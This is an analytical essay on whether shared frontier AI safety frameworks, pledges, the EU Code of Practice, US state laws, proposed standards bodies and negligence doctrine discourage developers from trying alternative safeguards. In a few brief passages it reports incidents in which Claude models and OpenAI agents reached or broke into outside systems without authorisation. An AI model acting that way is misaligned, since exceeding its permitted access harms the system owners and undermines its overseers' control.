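# Do Shared Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Discourage Developers from Trying Other Safeguards?

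## What shared safety frameworks are and how they might limit experimentation

Frontier AI safety frameworks are documents in which the developers of the most capable AI models set out how they test for severe dangers and respond to any they find. They began in 2023 as the policies of single companies. Since then, developers have also signed joint pledges, started work on common technical standards and, in Europe, signed up to a code that the law recognises. Common standards let outsiders compare companies and make it harder for a careless developer to undercut a careful one. But a voluntary standard may become so hard to refuse that nearly every affected developer complies, which makes it effectively mandatory. Developers may then stop trying other ways of making their models safe.

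A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model, such as filtering its outputs, restricting who can use it, or protecting its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the developer's controls. To find out which safeguards a model needs, developers run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A company framework is one developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it applies at each level of capability.

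Frameworks usually tie protections to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which new protections are required. OpenAI set one for biological and chemical weapons in Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then apply security controls while developing the model, and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, which a model reaches if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it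 plans a release. This wording specifies the result that safeguards must achieve but lets OpenAI choose how to achieve it.

### How company frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and twelve by March 2025.

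Not every signatory published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with on-device AI. Eight of the twenty signatories had thus produced either nothing or something narrower than a framework for severe risks. This is some evidence that signing alone does not make a framework effectively mandatory, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published one.

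METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements. The figures below are the counts from METR's March 2025 edition and its December edition.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
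| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 10 | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

Four counts rose in nine months and none fell, so the policies became slightly more alike. But the counts show only which topics a policy covers. A policy counts as having deployment safeguards whether its developer filters answers, vets customers or uses a safeguard no other developer uses. METR found that the policies differ in their details. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmark scores, which most of the others do not, and Cohere and NVIDIA stress risks specific to particular domains over catastrophe. Between the two editions, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

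The thresholds are more similar. In version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, Anthropic set a threshold for biological and other weapons at the point where a model could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. This is very close to OpenAI's "High" threshold.

### Four degrees of sharing

In the loosest sense, companies share a safety framework when their policies are similar. Twelve companies have written policies with much the same contents, but each can rewrite its own without asking the others, and companies do this. For example, METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026.

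A joint pledge binds its signatories more tightly, at least in reputation, because they have all signed the same text and none can amend it alone. The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026 is a current example.

A joint technical standard would be detailed enough for an engineer to check a model or a safeguard against it. Little of this kind exists yet, and the closest example in operation is the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. According to the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, its aims include better technical evaluations and benchmarks and a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in 2026.

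The far end of the range is a legally recognised standard. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the clearest case, because developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act.

The difficulty of leaving a framework depends heavily on how far it is shared. A company can change its own policy in a month, but to depart from a legally recognised code it has to persuade a regulator that its alternative is as good. Evidence about one degree of sharing is therefore of little use for judging another.

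### The two pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to build four layers of controls and audits:

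- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that faults are put right
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

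The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House also announced no means of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

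The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The promise of a shutdown mechanism comes closer to naming a particular safeguard than anything in the White House text.

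The list of endorsers has changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The wording also varies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits it.

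Signatories of the Paris Call "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, but the declaration creates no body to check compliance and no penalty for falling short. Where a country has no such standards, signatories have nothing to comply with. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it contains no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

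Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. Both texts mostly promise standards that have not yet been written. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had already agreed to set up or join a forum for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The detailed content of these two pledges can therefore explain little of any narrowing of developers' choices that had happened by late 2026.

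### The claim as a chain

An alternative safeguard is one that differs from what a shared framework names, or from what most developers use, and is meant to protect at least as well. The claim that shared frameworks discourage developers from trying such safeguards is really five claims in a row:

1. Developers adopt a common standard.
2. Refusing the standard becomes costly, whether through law, lawsuits, customers or reputation.
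3. The standard favours certain safeguards over others.
4. Proving that another safeguard is adequate costs more than using a favoured one.
5. Developers therefore try fewer alternatives than they would have tried without the standard.

The conclusion depends on every step of the argument, and each step can fail. Developers can sign on in name only, as did the Seoul signatories that never published a framework. They can also refuse to sign with little consequence, as Google and Meta did when they stayed out of the Paris Call but signed the American text.

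Much of the early evidence that refusing to join a shared framework hurts developers consists of fears about what might happen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (August 2026) described a voluntary US framework under which developers can give the government certain closed models for up to 30 days before release. Smaller and open-source labs feared that the market would come to favour closed models with a "government-approved" stamp. The fear is reasonable, since customers often treat official attention as a mark of quality, but it is still a prediction about how buyers will behave.

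A standard may also favour no particular safeguard. The White House signatories have agreed with one another to have controls, audits and a board committee, and a company could meet those requirements with filters, restricted access or a method nobody has thought of yet. Auditors check whether the controls work as intended. In practice, they may find it easier to approve a control they have seen before, but that preference would come from habit rather than the standard's text.

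The work of proving that a new safeguard is effective should be compared with the work of proving that a familiar one still is. A filter that worked on last year's model may fail on this year's, so the developer has to test it again. If retesting the filter takes nearly as much work as testing a new safeguard for the first time, the standard makes trying the alternative only slightly harder. The difference is larger where evaluators have ready-made tests for filters but none for the new safeguard.

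Even if the gap is wide, developers might keep looking for other safeguards because the ones they have do not work well enough. Mascellino recounted that, in the months before the White House accord, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached third-party systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta reported testing incidents of their own. Such incidents give a company a strong motive to find better safeguards, whatever a shared framework prescribes.

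The final link is also hard to test, because "fewer" implies a comparison with what developers would have done without a standard, which nobody can observe. Even if all developers used the same filter, that would not show that a standard had discouraged them from trying others, because they face similar threats and may have chosen the filter on its merits.

### Research, addition and replacement

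"Trying" a safeguard can mean different things. Suppose a developer filters its model's answers to catch instructions for making biological weapons, and its researchers suspect that leaving dangerous material out of the training data would protect just as well. The developer could study the idea on a small model that no customer will use. It could release a full-sized model trained on the reduced data and keep the filter running. Or it could switch the filter off and rely on the reduced data alone.

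Shared frameworks restrict small studies the least. They mostly concern models near the frontier, and some explicitly encourage research. For example, the 2023 White House commitments included work on interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its decisions) and on robustness against misuse.

Adding the new measure alongside the filter is harder, mainly because the developer must pay for both. The developer does not need to prove that the two are equivalent, since auditors can still see the filter in place. But it may learn less than it hoped, because the filter catches what the new measure misses. It can tell how well the new measure would work alone only if it records what reaches the filter.

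The chain would have its strongest effect on a decision to switch the filter off. The developer would give up a measure that auditors and customers recognise, bear sole responsibility for showing that the substitute is adequate, and take the blame if it is wrong. A standard could stop developers from replacing safeguards while barely affecting research or the addition of new ones. Research might still suffer later if managers conclude that a new safeguard can only add to the expense of the old ones.

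## How regulators and legislators turn voluntary standards into expected practice

Regulators and legislators can make a voluntary standard hard to refuse without requiring it. The European Union accepts adherence to its Code of Practice as evidence that a developer has met its legal duties, and asks developers that reject the Code to explain in more detail how they comply. California requires large developers to keep the safety promises they publish, and New York will do so from January 2027. The head of Google DeepMind has proposed a testing scheme that would start as voluntary and could become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

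### The EU's Code and the developers that do not sign it

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Article 55 adds heavier duties for the few developers whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must assess and reduce that risk. The Act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

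Article 55 lets a developer rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that does not adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses. The Commission can still examine the individual case of a developer that has signed, because the Code is only evidence of compliance.

The two routes differ in how much work they take. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and to treat those that need time to implement it as acting in good faith. Developers outside the Code must report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission also expects them to explain how those measures meet the Act's requirements, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their measures with the Code's.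 The Commission says they may face more requests for information and model access throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

A gap analysis compares a company's practice with the Code even if the company has refused the Code. Outside the Code, the developer that wants to rely on reduced training data instead of an output filter is free to argue that its method lowers the risk enough. But if it follows the Commission's suggestion, it has to list what the Code expects, mark where its own practice differs and defend each difference. A developer that refuses the Code therefore has more work to do justifying its practice the more that practice departs from the Code, while one that refuses on principle but uses familiar safeguards has little to defend.

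In the guidance, the gap analysis is only an example of an acceptable explanation, and the extra requests are only a possibility. A regulator also has good reason to ask more questions of a company whose methods it does not understand, and would have to do so even if no code existed. Still, a manager deciding whether to sign has to budget for answering those questions. Signatories also have an advantage if they face a fine, because the Commission can count commitments they have carried out under the Code in their favour.

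The Commission also has the stronger option of giving a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The AI Act does not specify what effect this would have. On one reading, every developer, including non-signatories, would have to demonstrate compliance by reference to the Code and could no longer use the alternative route. The Commission has so far only declared the Code adequate, and it still calls the Code voluntary.

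### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also order corrective measures, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese account that matches each power to its article of the Act.

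The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 analysis by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies were involved. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says the requests were sent that day. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

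Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code by now or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act, however, requires a developer outside the Code to meet the Act's duties, not the Code's chapters. Mätzler's wording is one lawyer's paraphrase and not an official position, but companies rely heavily on lawyers' advice when deciding how far to depart from a code. If other lawyers advise clients in the same terms, the alternative route will in practice become a second way of following the Code.

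Some evidence suggests that staying out of voluntary arrangements attracts regulators' attention. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two sets of requests from the Commission, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The copyright requests went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. But the law requires signatories and non-signatories alike to publish these summaries, so the Commission may have been enforcing the law as much as punishing companies for not taking part in the talks. The copyright requests are also weak evidence of how the Commission will treat an unfamiliar safeguard.

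Signing the Code, which promises lighter supervision, has not shielded companies from pressure over safety after visible failures. When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He also said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code.

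The Commission has few people to carry out such threats. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, roughly one for each company that received a letter. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of one OpenAI intrusion from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The small staff could either encourage or discourage unusual safeguards. The unit cannot pursue every company that departs from the Code, but it also has little time to study an unfamiliar method, and a submission laid out like the Code is quicker to read.

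The enforcement on record up to early December consists mainly of letters and warnings. It has made the threat more credible, but it has not yet shown that a developer with a sound alternative fares worse than a signatory, because the record includes no case in which the Commission assessed such an alternative.

### Who refused, and what refusal shows

The signatures are mixed evidence that developers are compelled to accept the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that accepted all of it. Meta declined to sign. xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

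The total of 28 signatories overstates how widely the Code's safety chapter applies, because the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, and many signatories are small firms that have none. The seven large American developers that had published company frameworks are a better test, and all of them except Meta accepted the safety chapter. We would expect roughly this pattern if the chapter were effectively mandatory, but also if signing required little new from these companies, which already had policies on much the same subjects, so we can't tell from the signatures alone which explanation is right.

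xAI's choice is informative here. A company that felt it had no option would probably have signed everything, whereas xAI seems to have weighed the chapters separately and judged two of them not worth the legal convenience. Yet the chapter it accepted is the one that deals with safeguards against severe harm. Its refusal is good evidence that developers can reject the EU's view of copyright, and poor evidence that they can reject its view of safety.

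Meta is the stronger counterexample. It has not signed the Code, although the AI Act's duties still apply to it. A company of its size can pay lawyers to write the explanations the Commission wants, but a smaller developer may find this much harder. The most useful evidence on the burden of refusing to sign would be a comparison of what Meta and a signatory with a similar model have each had to show the Commission.

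Signatories can also withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and when the Commission updates it, companies will be invited to sign the new version, so signing now doesn't commit them to a stricter text later. But a company that withdraws must immediately start giving the longer explanations expected of non-signatories, and journalists and customers can see that it has left because the Commission publishes the list of signatories. A company can therefore credibly threaten to withdraw in negotiations over the whole Code, but withdrawing is a poor way to replace a single safeguard.

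### California and New York: holding developers to their own frameworks

American states have started from company frameworks rather than a common code. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. It then required each large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

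The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The first on the list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require the developer to adopt them. It also does not define which practices have reached consensus, and no official approves the framework before it takes effect. A developer could write that its competitors filter outputs and explain why it does something else. But it has to address the consensus in a public document, so a developer that follows common practice has less to write and defend.

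SB 53 is stricter about a developer's departures from its own framework. If a developer promises a safeguard in its framework and then leaves it out, it has broken its duty to comply, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty (MoFo, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Misleading the public about its compliance is a separate breach. The law excuses reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance or catastrophic risk, but not a failure to follow the framework.

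A developer can avoid all this by changing the framework, but it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer's framework promises an output filter on every release, and the developer wants to switch the filter off for some customers to see how well reduced training data protects them. This is lawful if the developer first amends the framework and gives its reasons, which rivals, journalists and safety groups will read. Trials with outside specialists are easier, because the law does not count it as deployment when a developer shares a model mainly so that a third party can develop or evaluate it.

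The duty to comply may also affect how companies word their frameworks. A company that names a particular filter in its framework is bound to use that filter, so lawyers will tend to prefer looser wording, such as a promise of protections "appropriate to the risk." That would leave developers more room to try other safeguards, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a company had complied.

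Advocates of stronger regulation see developers' power to amend their own policies as a weakness in SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can change course simply by publishing an updated policy. It wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from industry best practice. That would turn common practice into law far more directly than anything in SB 53. The objection is fair about enforcement, but the power to amend also lets a Californian developer replace a safeguard without asking permission.

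ARI praised New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the better model because the legislature's bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. But on 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that align the Act with California's law from 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists no such bar on release in the amended Act. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, explain how it incorporates standards and industry best practices, and justify material changes within 30 days. Companies that fail to report or give inaccurate information face fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

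New York differs from California mainly in who can add detail to the law. The state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act "as needed", a general power that no Californian agency has. It could define what counts as an industry best practice, or require one, without new legislation. DWT expects the department may seek a leading role, as it has in cybersecurity. If it does, developers could be required to use safeguards they had previously only been asked to discuss.

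Both laws may also be short-lived. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers these two prime targets. By contrast, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported.

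### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, set out a path from voluntary to compulsory testing. The US government would establish a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under federal supervision. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

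The body would first choose benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier. Developers of those models would then volunteer them for review up to 30 days before release, much as they already can with the federal government under the voluntary framework of August 2026. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and the body would revise the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start". Once the tests had proved effective, "formalisation could quickly follow", and developers could then deploy a frontier model in the US market only after it had passed. The rule could apply to both foreign and American models, whether open or closed, but would exempt models below the frontier.

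Whether the tests discourage alternative safeguards depends largely on what they measure. A developer could use any effective safeguard to pass a test of whether a model will help a novice make a weapon. But Hassabis also wants the assessments to ensure certain best practices, including specific methods such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. A developer that had found a better way to monitor its model's reasoning than reading its text could fail on that point, and once the assessments were formalised, a failure would keep the model off the American market.

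Quarterly revision would reduce this problem, since the body could drop a requirement within months of learning that it no longer helped. But a developer that spent a year on a new safeguard would face perhaps four versions of the test, so building for the current version would be less risky. How much this discouraged new safeguards would depend on whether revisions mostly replaced outdated benchmarks, as Hassabis suggests, or changed what developers had to do to pass.

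*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the proposal and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk spoke warmly of it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs the safety research organisation LawZero, thought it too weak. He accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from a voluntary system to a mandatory one, and for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis makes the move to a mandatory system conditional on the tests working, but he gives no date and does not say who would decide whether they work.

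Bengio worries that voluntary rules do not stop careless companies. A roadmap for making the voluntary tests compulsory would also affect how developers choose safeguards. If they knew when the tests would become compulsory and what evidence would count, they could try alternatives beforehand and argue for changes. Without one, a cautious developer may treat the tests as binding from the start, because they could become binding at short notice.

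FINRA's record gives reason to doubt that such a body would compel anyone. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages find paying them cheaper than complying. A consulting firm found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in its first year with that power, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. A body that lenient would do little to discourage developers from trying other safeguards, but also little to improve safety.

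### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but this federal version of the plan stalled because the order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in Chinese). Zuckerberg's reported advice is further evidence that companies are not simply forced to accept standards, since a company that dislikes a coming standard can sometimes help stop it.

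Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing in September, according to sources cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was planned to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

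People familiar with the plan gave it four main functions, by 李's account:

- supporting third-party tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The work on existing commitments could matter most for developers' choice of safeguards. The joint pledges are mostly general, and a company can satisfy them in many ways. A body that spelled out how to satisfy them could preserve or remove that freedom, depending on how it wrote the details. Accreditation could have a similar effect indirectly, if auditors learned to look for the safeguards the Authority had trained them on.

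In late September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already does some testing. Some members wanted more tests than the Center can run with its current resources. The group was still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached a few of them. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planners had not set out any enforcement powers either. Without them, the Authority could expel or criticise a company that broke its rules, but anything stronger would have to come from governments, courts or customers that chose to rely on its standards.

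The six signatories of the White House accord of 29 September, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to meet regularly and write updated safety standards, which is close to the Authority's purpose. The two efforts could merge, or they could produce different standards, in which case a developer that disliked one could point to its compliance with the other.

The Authority's scope is the most contested question. It would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Its planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their models could come under the standards later if they reached the capability threshold. Some people in the industry told The Information that this could create a barrier to entry, particularly if open-model developers did not help write the rules.

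Their worry is reasonable, although the first-round exemption would temporarily spare these developers the cost of testing. The founders sell access to their strongest models and run them on computers they control, so they can filter answers or cut off a customer. A developer that releases its weights gives up most of that control and has to rely on safeguards that persist in the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If the standards are written for developers who can monitor every user, an open model may be unable to meet them however safe it is. Hassabis's plan would at least give open-source representatives seats on the board. The companies planning the Authority had not yet decided who could join.

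## How courts, insurers and customers treat departures from common practice

A developer that satisfies every regulator may still have to defend an unusual safeguard in court. If its model injures someone, the victim can sue for negligence, and the lawyers will probably tell the jury what other developers do to prevent the same harm. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can find the whole industry careless. Insurers and corporate customers also have reason to ask about common practice, partly because they expect courts to consider it.

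### Negligence and the standard of care

Under negligence law, an injured person can recover damages by showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position, and it does not require perfect safety. Victims bear the loss themselves if the defendant struck a reasonable balance between the cost of accidents and the cost of precautions (Henderson 2016).

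Courts look at an industry's usual practice, which lawyers call custom, because it shows which precautions are known and affordable. Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters* reproduces a standard example, Trimarco v. Klein (1982). A tenant sued his landlord over injuries from ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure, and the evidence showed that shatterproof glass was becoming the industry standard. New York's highest court held that a jury could treat the landlord's failure to follow that practice as evidence of negligence if it also found the practice reasonable.

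The landlord in Trimarco had used glass plainly worse than the customary kind, whereas a developer with an alternative safeguard claims that it protects at least as well as the common one. The court's reasoning allows that argument, but custom would still be evidence against the developer.

### The T.J. Hooper

The best-known limit on custom comes from a shipping case. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after hearing the morning report or a similar one. The evening forecast was worse. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board were the masters' own and did not work. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios.

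Judge Learned Hand, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. Following custom is therefore not a complete defence. Hand's broadest statements went further than the case required, however, because he also found "no custom at all" about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, so he needed only to decide that the careful ones were right.

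Hand's reasoning gives frontier AI developers a motive to look beyond a shared framework. Once one company shows that a cheap safeguard works, rivals that ignore it may be negligent, even if the framework never mentions it. But a tug could carry a radio without giving up its lookout or barometer, so the ruling supports adding a safeguard much more strongly than it supports switching off the output filter everyone else uses and relying on reduced training data instead.

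### Why custom may penalise innovators

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts' reliance on custom in effect taxes innovators and subsidizes companies that copy conventional technology. They say courts presume that a defendant who ignored a customary safety measure was negligent, and that the defendant must then rebut this presumption, which is often very difficult.

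Other legal rules also make it harder to defend a departure from common practice. After an unusual accident, a court may let the jury infer negligence from the accident itself. Customary precautions help a defendant avoid that inference, but a novel precaution may not. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which could be a serious obstacle to defending a new AI safeguard if only its builders understand it well.

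Parchomovsky and Stein imagine a doctor who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method leaves 2% of patients with permanent spinal damage, compared with 5% under the customary treatment, and costs the same. Doctors who use her method may have to compensate every patient it fails, while doctors who use the customary treatment may win every case.

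They think a large improvement will probably reach the market despite the risk of liability. But they expect many inventors to finish their research, which they assume carries no liability, and then decline to sell the result. They expect others to make only small improvements to conventional methods. This fits the distinction between studying an alternative safeguard and replacing a familiar one with it.

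It is uncertain how far the argument applies to AI. Parchomovsky and Stein's example comes from medicine, where customary care is close to being the legal standard, and Hand's rule gives custom less authority in other industries. The example also shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. They accept that custom makes trials more predictable and protects defendants from the whims of juries, which matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model at all.

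### An illustration

In this invented example, two safeguards cost the same to run, and each failure of either one causes harm of 100. The customary safeguard fails 2% of the time and the new one 1%, so their expected harms are 2 and 1.

If courts excuse everyone who follows custom, a developer that uses the customary safeguard pays nothing when it fails. If they find a developer negligent for using the new safeguard in 60% of failures, then with a 1% failure rate and a harm of 100, its expected liability is 1% × 60% × 100, or 0.6. The developer has halved the expected harm but taken on a liability that its rivals avoid. Improving the safeguard further would reduce that liability without eliminating it. Even a safeguard that failed once in 10,000 times would carry an expected liability of 0.006.

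The result changes when courts give custom less weight:

| How courts decide | Expected liability, customary safeguard | Expected liability, new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Following custom is a complete defence; departing from it is negligent in 60% of failures | 0 | 0.6 |
| Custom is only evidence; users of the customary safeguard lose 30% of cases and users of the new one lose 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
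| Courts weigh only costs and risks, and find both safeguards reasonable | 0 | 0 |
| Courts weigh only costs and risks, and find use of the customary safeguard negligent in 60% of failures | 1.2 | 0 |

In the last case, which applies Hand's reasoning to a developer that kept using an inferior safeguard, the innovator faces lower liability costs than that developer. In the second case, their costs are equal because the customary safeguard fails twice as often but its users lose half as large a share of their cases. The penalty for departing from custom can therefore disappear even if courts still give custom some weight.

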